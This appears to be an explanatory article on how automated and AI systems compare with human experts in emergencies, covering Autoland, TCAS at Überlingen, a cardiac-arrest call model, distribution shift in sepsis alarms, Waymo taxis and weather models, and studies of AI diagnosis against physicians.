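Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed its Autoland system for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure, since people at high altitude soon lose consciousness without extra oxygen. According to Pulse Kenya (2025), the system then chooses an airport based on fuel, weather and runway length, flies there, and broadcasts its plan to air traffic control.

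Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

The two pilots were conscious and could have switched the system off during the emergency. Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that they chose to let it fly while they monitored it because the flying conditions were complex. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the head of the company that operated the aircraft called this "conservative judgment".

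Autoland's automatic radio call, quoted in King Air Magazine, mistakenly announced "pilot incapacitation" and said the plane would land in 19 minutes, although both pilots were capable. The system had detected low cabin pressure, which doesn't show whether the pilots had their masks on. The error led to wrong news reports but did no harm, because controllers should clear the way in either case. This single landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but not that it landed more safely than the pilots would have.

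### Collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives instructions, and in both aircraft at Überlingen it was up to the pilots to carry them out. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, explains how it works. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how soon each one will reach its closest point. For two aircraft flying straight at each other, this is roughly:

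time left = distance / closing speed

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before the projected closest approach. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb". Two aircraft closing at 900 knots are 8.75 nautical miles apart at that moment. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

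On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also handling a late arrival at another screen about three metres away. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and the visual collision warning on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call him.

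The German accident investigators, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last 50 seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a rapid descent | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew start down as TCAS instructs them to climb | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they do |
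| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report their descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A co-pilot who had no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was "climb". The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

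The investigators concluded that each crew had followed its own airline's procedures. The Tupolev crew's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing crew's manual gave priority to TCAS. The TCAS manufacturer's guide was ambiguous because it described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also required pilots to follow TCAS commands.

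If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would not have collided. But the controller's order would probably have worked too if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level at 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below that altitude when they collided. The danger came from combining the two sets of instructions. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions on his screen, and the TCAS computers had no information about his order.

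A near-collision in January 2001, the year before, had been a warning. A Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's crew obeyed the controller despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed its TCAS instruction to descend. TCAS did not resolve the conflict. The pilots avoided a collision because they could see each other, and the 747 dived under the DC-10. Nine people were seriously injured, but nobody died.

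After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its rules to stress that pilots must follow a resolution advisory and never manoeuvre against it. The changes applied from 27 November 2003. Engineers also revised TCAS, whose design had always assumed that both crews would obey. Version 7.1, published in June 2008, can reverse its instructions in more situations where one crew does the opposite of what it was told.

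The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller for only a few seconds. TCAS has priority then because it coordinates both aircraft directly and measures their movements continually, while a controller has to notice the problem, decide and speak. Controllers keep aircraft apart the rest of the time.

### An AI that listens to emergency calls

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient needs chest compressions within minutes. The emergency dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what a frightened caller says. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that dispatchers miss up to a quarter of arrests during the first call.

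Copenhagen's ambulance service tested a system for recognizing cardiac arrests during emergency calls. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes its two parts, a neural network that turns speech into text and a classifier that judges from the text whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest. Both learned from data. The system updates its estimate of the probability every second and alerts the dispatcher when it passes a threshold, but gives no reasons for its alerts.

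*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared the model with dispatchers on 169,049 calls, 1,110 of which concerned confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

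The model detected more cardiac arrests but raised many more false alarms. Almost all calls concern something other than cardiac arrest, so even a small drop in specificity adds many false alarms, and more than four in five of the model's alerts were wrong. A lower alert threshold alone might explain both differences.

The researchers also ran a randomised trial of the alerts. When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the software showed or hid the alert at random. Among confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). The alerts did not help dispatchers recognise arrests sooner either, although the model was about 20 seconds faster than they were.

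The trial was poorly suited to detecting a benefit, so a modest one remains possible. The researchers had planned for an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, which made 9.5 points the largest possible improvement. The rate was high because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which were presumably easier for people to recognise too.

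Dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 arrests with an alert on the screen, though they had some reason to doubt the alerts because so many were false. The researchers calculated that following every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on how many ambulances a city can spare. The model also missed a quarter of all calls during the trial because its servers were too small, and measures of its accuracy would not show this.

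### Why these systems work

The systems differ in how they decide and in how much they do.

| System | Basis of its decisions | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Written rules and a terrain map | Flies the escape |
| Garmin Autoland | Written rules and an airport database | Flies and lands the aircraft |
| TCAS | Written rules | Instructs the pilots |
| Copenhagen call model | Patterns learned from recorded calls | Alerts a dispatcher |

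The three aviation systems respond to dangers that instruments can detect by measuring the distance to the ground, the pressure in the cabin, or the time until two aircraft meet. Engineers also know the right response in advance. An aircraft about to hit the ground should pull up whatever the pilot's mission, so the computer doesn't need to understand the mission. The captain of Vincennes had no action that was right in every case, and first had to work out what kind of aircraft was approaching.

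Because the task is so narrow, engineers can test most of the situations that matter, but not all of them. On Qantas Flight 72, for example, the stall protection acted on false data. At Überlingen, the designers had not tested how people would behave because they assumed that crews would obey the system. Mistakes by these systems usually do little harm, although a missile fired needlessly can destroy an airliner. A needless pull-up delays a fighter pilot by a few seconds, and an ambulance sent needlessly wastes a journey.

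Three of the four systems follow rules that people wrote, so their success is weak evidence about AI that learns from examples. The Copenhagen model did learn from examples, and it was almost as accurate in live use as in an earlier test on recorded calls, where its sensitivity was 84.1% and its specificity 97.3%. However, both tests used calls to the same service in the same city, and a driverless car has to deal with a much wider range of situations.

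The evidence also gives limited support to the idea that automatic systems do better because they lack emotion. The three F-16 pilots described here were unconscious when Auto GCAS saved them, and a calm pilot who had blacked out would have needed the same help. Its advantage over a frightened but conscious pilot is harder to establish, since overload and fixation on a target can come from stress or from having too much to do.

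## AI failures when conditions differ from the training data

The Copenhagen call model worked in the city where it was trained, but many systems have to work in conditions that differ from their training data. This mismatch, called distribution shift, is more likely in emergencies because they are rare and differ from one another.

The weakness comes from how these systems learn. Training adjusts a model to fit past cases as closely as possible, so it keeps any pattern that improves the fit, even if the pattern is unrelated to the cause of the danger. The model still produces a score for a case unlike any in the data, but nothing in training controls what that score will be. Auto GCAS has less of this problem because its engineers programmed in the physics of a pull-up, which is the same over unfamiliar terrain.

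### Three ways conditions can change

AI systems can become less accurate when inputs differ from their training data. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin cancer diagnosis, describes a 2019 competition between programs that identify skin lesions from images. The best program's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of image to 58.8% on images that better reflected the variety in real clinics. Diagnoses missing from the training data were especially difficult. A program that can only choose among the diseases it has learned will label a new disease as one of them, when it would be safer to leave the case to a doctor. Rule-based systems can fail in a similar way, as when Soviet satellites registered sunlit clouds as missiles.

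AI systems can also perform worse when familiar inputs appear at different frequencies than in training. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* followed a system from development to use in a Vietnamese hospital. About 48% of its training X-rays were abnormal, compared with 28% at the hospital. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. The lower frequency of abnormal X-rays alone accounts for some of this drop. With sensitivity and specificity both held at 83.6%, the F1 score would fall from 0.83 to 0.74. Rarity during training probably explains some of the rest. Many of the abnormal X-rays that the system missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of its training examples.

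The link between a sign and an outcome can change too. The first version of a widely used American sepsis alarm treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Antibiotics are a useful sign when doctors give them mainly to patients they suspect of having a serious infection. But if a hospital started giving them as a precaution to everyone admitted with a new virus, a prescription would no longer mean that a doctor suspected sepsis, and the alarm would overestimate the risk for the whole ward.

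*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 AI systems for reading medical scans, which found that 81% were less accurate on external data. For nearly a quarter, the area under the curve (AUC) fell by at least 0.1. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some models had learned to rely on irrelevant features, such as marks left by a particular scanner. If a hospital uses one scanner mostly for its sickest patients, a model can score well there by recognising the scanner, then fail in a hospital with different equipment.

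### The Epic sepsis alarm

The alarm that used antibiotics as a sign came from Epic Systems, a company whose software runs the patient records of many American hospitals. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against 38,455 stays in their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The alarm went off in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, so it caught 843:

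sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

specificity = 29,775 / 35,903 = 83%

share of alarms that were correct = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The AUC of Epic's sepsis alarm was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The alarm caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors could have learned something new from it in only 7% of all sepsis cases.

Some of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from how sepsis was defined and timed rather than from distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh's team used a stricter definition and left out scores from after a clinician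 had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but measured something else. However, a hospital that wants early warning gains little from a model that mostly flags cases its doctors already suspect.

The COVID-19 pandemic then changed which patients were in hospital and which diseases they had. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the alarm's behaviour in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35% because hospitals cancelled planned operations, yet daily alarms rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alarm each day rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alarms off in April 2020.

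The comparison did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alarms may have been correct. The remaining patients were sicker on average, and more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to the alarm for bacterial sepsis, and that response may have been wrong for a virus. Extra alarms also take up nurses' time when they are busiest.

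In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. The researchers set the threshold in each health system so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

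| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Specificity | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A score of 20 would therefore set off an alarm in Michigan but not in the other three. The model did worst in the two specialist centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. When it was right, it typically raised the alarm 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first test or treatment for sepsis, which is an advantage over people. But most alarms are false. A hospital that counted every score above the threshold would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical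 Prediction Model of Sepsis* similarly found about 24 false alerts for each true one.

Adjusting a model to local patients reduces one cause of distribution shift, but it would not have prepared the alarm for COVID-19, because no hospital had past patients with the disease. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Models that missed critical patients

Researchers usually test a model on cases set aside from its training dataset, so conditions that were rare in training are also rare in the test. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) built harder tests for models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They took the records of real intensive-care patients who had survived with healthy readings, then changed one or more readings to dangerous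 levels for the full 48 hours of the record. A useful model should predict a much higher risk of death after these changes.

Three models trained on data from a Boston hospital recognised only 22% to 38% of cases in which one vital sign was critical. One of them, a neural network, barely reacted to low blood oxygen. The models also missed 66% of the brain injuries simulated with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. For a patient who opened their eyes and spoke normally but did not move, the neural network estimated a 1% risk of death. When the researchers improved the patient's movement score slightly, the estimate rose to 58%.

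These figures come from artificial cases and are not miss rates from a real ward. The models were research versions of common types, not bedside products, and a patient with one extreme reading and otherwise perfect health for two days is unusual. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from medical literature. Still, a nurse would respond to dangerously low oxygen whatever the other readings were, and so would a cheap monitor with a fixed limit. Pias and colleagues conclude that designers should build medical knowledge into such models, which would make them partly rule-based.

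### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Fortune (2025) reported that some had their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of a junction, so drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that day.

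Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its cars "successfully" handled 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally sent requests for a remote employee to confirm that their choice was safe. In normal conditions such requests were presumably rare enough for the staff to answer. The power cut increased the number of dark signals, and so many requests came at once that they overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond, as the company acknowledged in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. The cars had a rule for dark signals, but the remote checks depended on those signals being rare.

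San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported after a hearing on 2 March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The first figure may count some cars more than once, since Fortune put the local fleet in the hundreds. Waymo counted signals and the authority counted stalls, so the two figures can't be combined into a failure rate. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. That is plausible, but it does not explain why Waymo's cars stood still while human drivers went around them.

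A car that stops and requests help when its software is unsure avoids the error of the skin program, which gives a diagnosis even for a disease unknown to it. But this works only if someone is free to respond, and a disaster can make every car in a fleet request help at once or cut the connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo has since updated its software to give the cars information about regional power cuts.

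### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting allows a stricter test, because researchers can check exactly which conditions are missing from a model's training data. Traditional forecasting models solve equations of atmospheric motion, which hold at any temperature, while AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained an AI weather model after removing all category 3 to 5 hurricanes from its data. When they tested it on category 5 storms, it forecast much weaker ones. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

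A global study by Zhang and colleagues in 2026 found that three leading AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind would break local records, and by how much. The models' errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that this result comes more from the type of forecast than from AI itself. The three models each produced a single forecast, and their training rewarded predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow will be either 38°C or 44°C with equal probability, and the local record is 42°C. The average is 41°C, which does not break the record, even though there is a 50% chance that the record will fall. If researchers examine only days when a record fell, even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low.

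Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts, which users can use to estimate the probability of record-breaking weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on records set over land in 2022. They scored the forecasts on days with and without records, so that both misses and false alarms counted. The AI models did better for heat and cold at almost every forecast length from two to ten days. For heat, their advantage grew when records were broken by larger margins, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank with larger margins and longer forecasts.

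*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also found that such models missed far fewer heat records than the physics-based system. This does not rule out limits on how far AI models can go beyond their training data, but any such limits did not make them worse than the physics-based system. Even some older AI models may contain more information about extremes than their raw forecasts suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, once all the forecasts were statistically corrected, those older models were more informative than the physics-based model in most settings.

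The choice of test affects these results. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of single-forecast models could reverse when they changed only the dataset used as the true weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) therefore tests three AI models and a physics-based model the same way to find out why earlier studies disagreed.

A local record is also only mildly unfamiliar to the models. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the models learned from both places. This would fit the hurricane experiment, in which a model could handle a type of storm missing from its training data for one ocean, but not a type missing from the data for every ocean. A crisis planner should therefore check whether the data include a similar event from anywhere, not just from the local area.

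### Are language models less brittle?

Language models learn from such a wide range of text that few situations are completely new to them, so they might fail less often in unusual conditions. Their accuracy on easy questions is now very high but not perfectly consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It included only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than for everyday questions.

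The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best averaged 86%, and the best of all, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, the figure would be lower:

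0.97¹⁶ = 61%

The models did better than this because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got wrong only on some tries. A second try can correct only the second kind of error.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. A model would need the same abilities to judge from a photograph how many people are trapped. Another 8% of the wrong answers were small-scale examples of distribution shift, in which the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored the detail that had changed. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different.

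Less time to reason also made some models less consistent. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for 16 correct answers fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but hardly changed on images. Some other models' scores barely fell. A model forced to answer quickly may therefore be less reliable than one would expect from its best test scores, although this effect is not stress.

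Ideally, an AI system would indicate when it lacks the information to handle an unfamiliar case. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, penalising wrong answers but not questions the model declines to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In September 2026, the firm reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra was no less accurate (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

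These rates cover only the questions a model could not answer correctly, so a high rate does not mean that most of its answers are guesses. Recalling facts also differs from judging an emergency, and medical language models need their own tests. But the drop from 92% to 51% shows that developers can make language models guess less. GPT-6 Astra was among the five most consistent models in Kelly's test, yet it guessed on about half of the questions it could not answer correctly, so a buyer cannot infer how often a model guesses from its consistency, or vice versa.

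### Experts in unfamiliar situations

Human experts also perform worse when a situation is new. When an emergency they had practised came unexpectedly, the airline pilots in the simulator studies responded less well to it, and neither pilot on Air France 447 mentioned the stall warning. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, and 20 of the 24 did not notice it. Eye-tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

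The radiologists' failure resembles that of a program trained to find only one thing. But a radiologist who noticed the gorilla would have known immediately that it did not belong there, whereas a program that can only output a probability of cancer has no way to report it. Also, nobody's health depended on spotting the gorilla, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether radiologists miss dangers they are supposed to find.

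Experts also miss familiar dangers. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* reports that nurses and physicians often do not recognise when a patient is getting worse. Failures to recognise or act on a patient's decline contribute to an estimated 15% of avoidable hospital deaths. Like the models, people can answer a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. People answered 91% of the final test questions correctly on a single try, a lower score than the best models achieved, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. The researchers did not ask people the same questions repeatedly, so their consistency is unknown.

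People can therefore fail in unfamiliar situations too. Their advantage is that they can notice when a system no longer fits the circumstances and change the procedure, as the nurses and managers in Michigan did. They also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while copies of the same software can all stop at once.

### How many unfamiliar cases cancel the AI's advantage?

An invented example shows how much unfamiliar cases matter. Suppose that danger is present in 5% of cases, a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. The average cost per case is then:

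expected cost = 0.05 × (1 − sensitivity) × 20 + 0.95 × (1 − specificity) × 1

| Decision-maker and type of case | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, familiar | 80% | 85% | 0.2 + 0.1425 = 0.3425 |
| AI, familiar | 90% | 90% | 0.1 + 0.095 = 0.195 |
| AI, unfamiliar | 50% | 70% | 0.5 + 0.285 = 0.785 |
| Human, unfamiliar, if performance also falls | 70% | 80% | 0.3 + 0.19 = 0.49 |

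If the human does equally well in all cases, the AI loses its advantage when the share of unfamiliar cases, u, makes the two costs equal:

0.195 × (1 − u) + 0.785 × u = 0.3425

u = (0.3425 − 0.195) / (0.785 − 0.195) = 25%

If the human also does worse in unfamiliar cases, the AI keeps its advantage for longer:

0.195 × (1 − u) + 0.785 × u = 0.3425 × (1 − u) + 0.49 × u

u = 0.1475 / (0.1475 + 0.295) = 33%

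With these figures, the break-even share would be the same if a miss were weighted 100 instead of 20, because the AI's lead in familiar cases (10 percentage points of sensitivity and 5 of specificity) has the same two-to-one ratio as its losses in unfamiliar cases. If the AI mainly lost sensitivity in unfamiliar cases, as the hospital models seem to, a higher weight on misses would lower the break-even share.

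The calculation behind the threshold of 25% or 33% averages over all cases, but unfamiliar cases often come together, as they did in the pandemic and the power cut. Because most emergencies resemble earlier ones, the AI can do better than the human over a year and still do worse during a run of unfamiliar cases. Suppose that only 5% of an emergency service's cases in a year are unfamiliar. The AI's average loss per case over the year is 0.22 and the human's is about 0.35. If all the unfamiliar cases fall within the same 18 days, however, the AI's average loss during those days is 0.785 and the human's is 0.49.

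The service could avoid this loss by switching the AI off for those 18 days, but someone would have to recognise the change quickly. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alarm between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

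## AI tested against emergency physicians

Emergency medicine offers the most direct comparisons of AI with human experts, because hospitals usually find out later what was wrong with a patient and keep the record. Researchers can give an old record to a physician and a language model, ask each for a diagnosis, and compare both answers with the hospital's final diagnosis. Several teams did this in 2026, and the AI usually scored higher. But the physicians in these tests sat at a computer and had no patient to treat.

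### Seventy-six patients in Boston

A team from Harvard Medical School, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and other institutions published the best-known comparison in *Science* on 30 April 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons step by step before it answers. They compared it with two attending physicians, meaning doctors who have finished their training, on the records of 76 real emergency patients. The team had described its method in an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024):

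1. The researchers randomly chose patients who had come to the emergency room during a two-week period and whom the hospital had then admitted to a general ward or intensive care.
2. They copied what the record contained at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient's urgency, when an emergency physician had examined the patient, and when the patient reached the ward.
3. At each point, o1 and the two physicians read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses.
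4. Two other physicians, who had worked out the true diagnosis from the complete record, graded the lists without knowing who had written them.

Software had reduced every answer to a plain ranked list of diseases, which made it hard to tell whether the answer came from a person or a machine. When the two graders had to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. A list passed if it contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

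| Point in the patient's visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, nine more than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients, and only the differences at the first two points were statistically significant. o1 and both physicians did better with more information, but the later extracts also contained the treating doctors' reasoning and, at admission, their assessment and plan, so the added information was partly other doctors' conclusions.

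The two physicians specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and two people are too few to represent either group. The scoring also did not count false alarms. A wrong diagnosis on a list did not lower the score if the list also included the right one, and because every patient was ill enough to be admitted, nobody could lose points for suspecting a serious illness in a healthy person.

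Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept because emergency department staff mostly decide whom to treat first, whom to admit and what to do immediately. Their other experiments come a little closer to those decisions. On five written cases about what to do next, a preview version of o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians who could use their usual reference sources. On a set of teaching cases, it listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but this was not significantly better than the results of attending physicians or doctors still in training. The second result matters more for a crisis because it concerns missed diagnoses, but it rests on only 18 cases.

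AI has done less well in other tests of the same skill. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarises a study that tested 21 language models on standardised cases. The models did relatively well at naming the final diagnosis but consistently struggled with the differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions a doctor considers while evidence is limited.

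### Physicians without an emergency

The study did not test whether AI could help staff in "stressful, time-sensitive situations", though Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients* took the findings to suggest that it could, and it may well. The two physicians never met the patients, and their answers did not affect anyone's care. They had no other patients waiting, and the paper mentions neither a deadline nor any measurement of stress. o1's lead therefore needs an explanation other than stress, such as a wider knowledge of diseases or more even attention to the details in the text.

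Its lead over physicians in a real emergency could be larger or smaller. If the information stayed the same, the lead would be:

lead over stressed physicians = lead over calm physicians + accuracy that physicians lose to stress

The Boston study estimates only the first term on the right, at about 12 and 17 percentage points at triage. The second term is unknown, but it could be small or even negative, because the laboratory experiments on stress found mostly small losses and an occasional gain. Researchers could measure it by having the same physicians read half the records when rested and half at the end of a night shift.

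### An agent that orders its own tests

An AI that only reads a record compiled by someone else skips much of a physician's work, such as deciding what to ask and which tests to order. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent built to do this work too. An agent is a language model that can take actions through other software. MIRA starts with only the patient's main complaint. It then questions a simulated patient by chat, orders examinations, blood tests and scans in a copy of a hospital record system, gives a diagnosis, prescribes treatment and arranges admission. Another language model plays the patient and answers only from the real patient's documented history.

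MIRA gave the right diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 real cases covering eight illnesses. It recognised appendicitis in 146 of 148 cases but pneumonia in only 72.4%. Physicians at German hospitals then worked on 311 of the cases with the same simulated patients and tests. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of two specialists and four doctors in training.

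Some of this lead came from MIRA's thoroughness. It asked for physical examination results in 97% of cases, compared with 88% for the four specialists, though few doctors would skip the examination for one in eight real patients. MIRA also ordered 51% of the blood values that the original hospital had measured, compared with 28% for the specialists. Hospital doctors normally order many blood values at once as a panel, but the researchers left panels out to make the task harder for the AI. The physicians had to tick individual values from a list of 246, which takes a person far more time and effort than it takes a program.

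The choice of cases also made the test easier than an ordinary shift. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose diagnosis on admission from the emergency department matched the diagnosis on discharge. This removed patients whose illness had at first looked like something else, who would be the most likely to reveal a distribution shift. It also means that the Boston physicians who originally treated these patients had diagnosed every case correctly. The selection makes their perfect score an unfair measure of their accuracy, but the score does show that emergency staff could diagnose these cases at the time. This suggests that the simulation itself made the German physicians somewhat less accurate.

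The researchers tested admission decisions separately, on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and of blood clots in the lungs. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed, and also 9 of the 42 who could have gone home:

sensitivity = 38 / 38 = 100%

specificity = 33 / 42 = 79%

It is sensible to admit some patients needlessly if that avoids missing anyone who needs admission. However, the researchers chose these two illnesses because doctors already have simple point scores for deciding who needs admission. They based the right answers on those scores, so a nurse with a printed checklist might have done as well.

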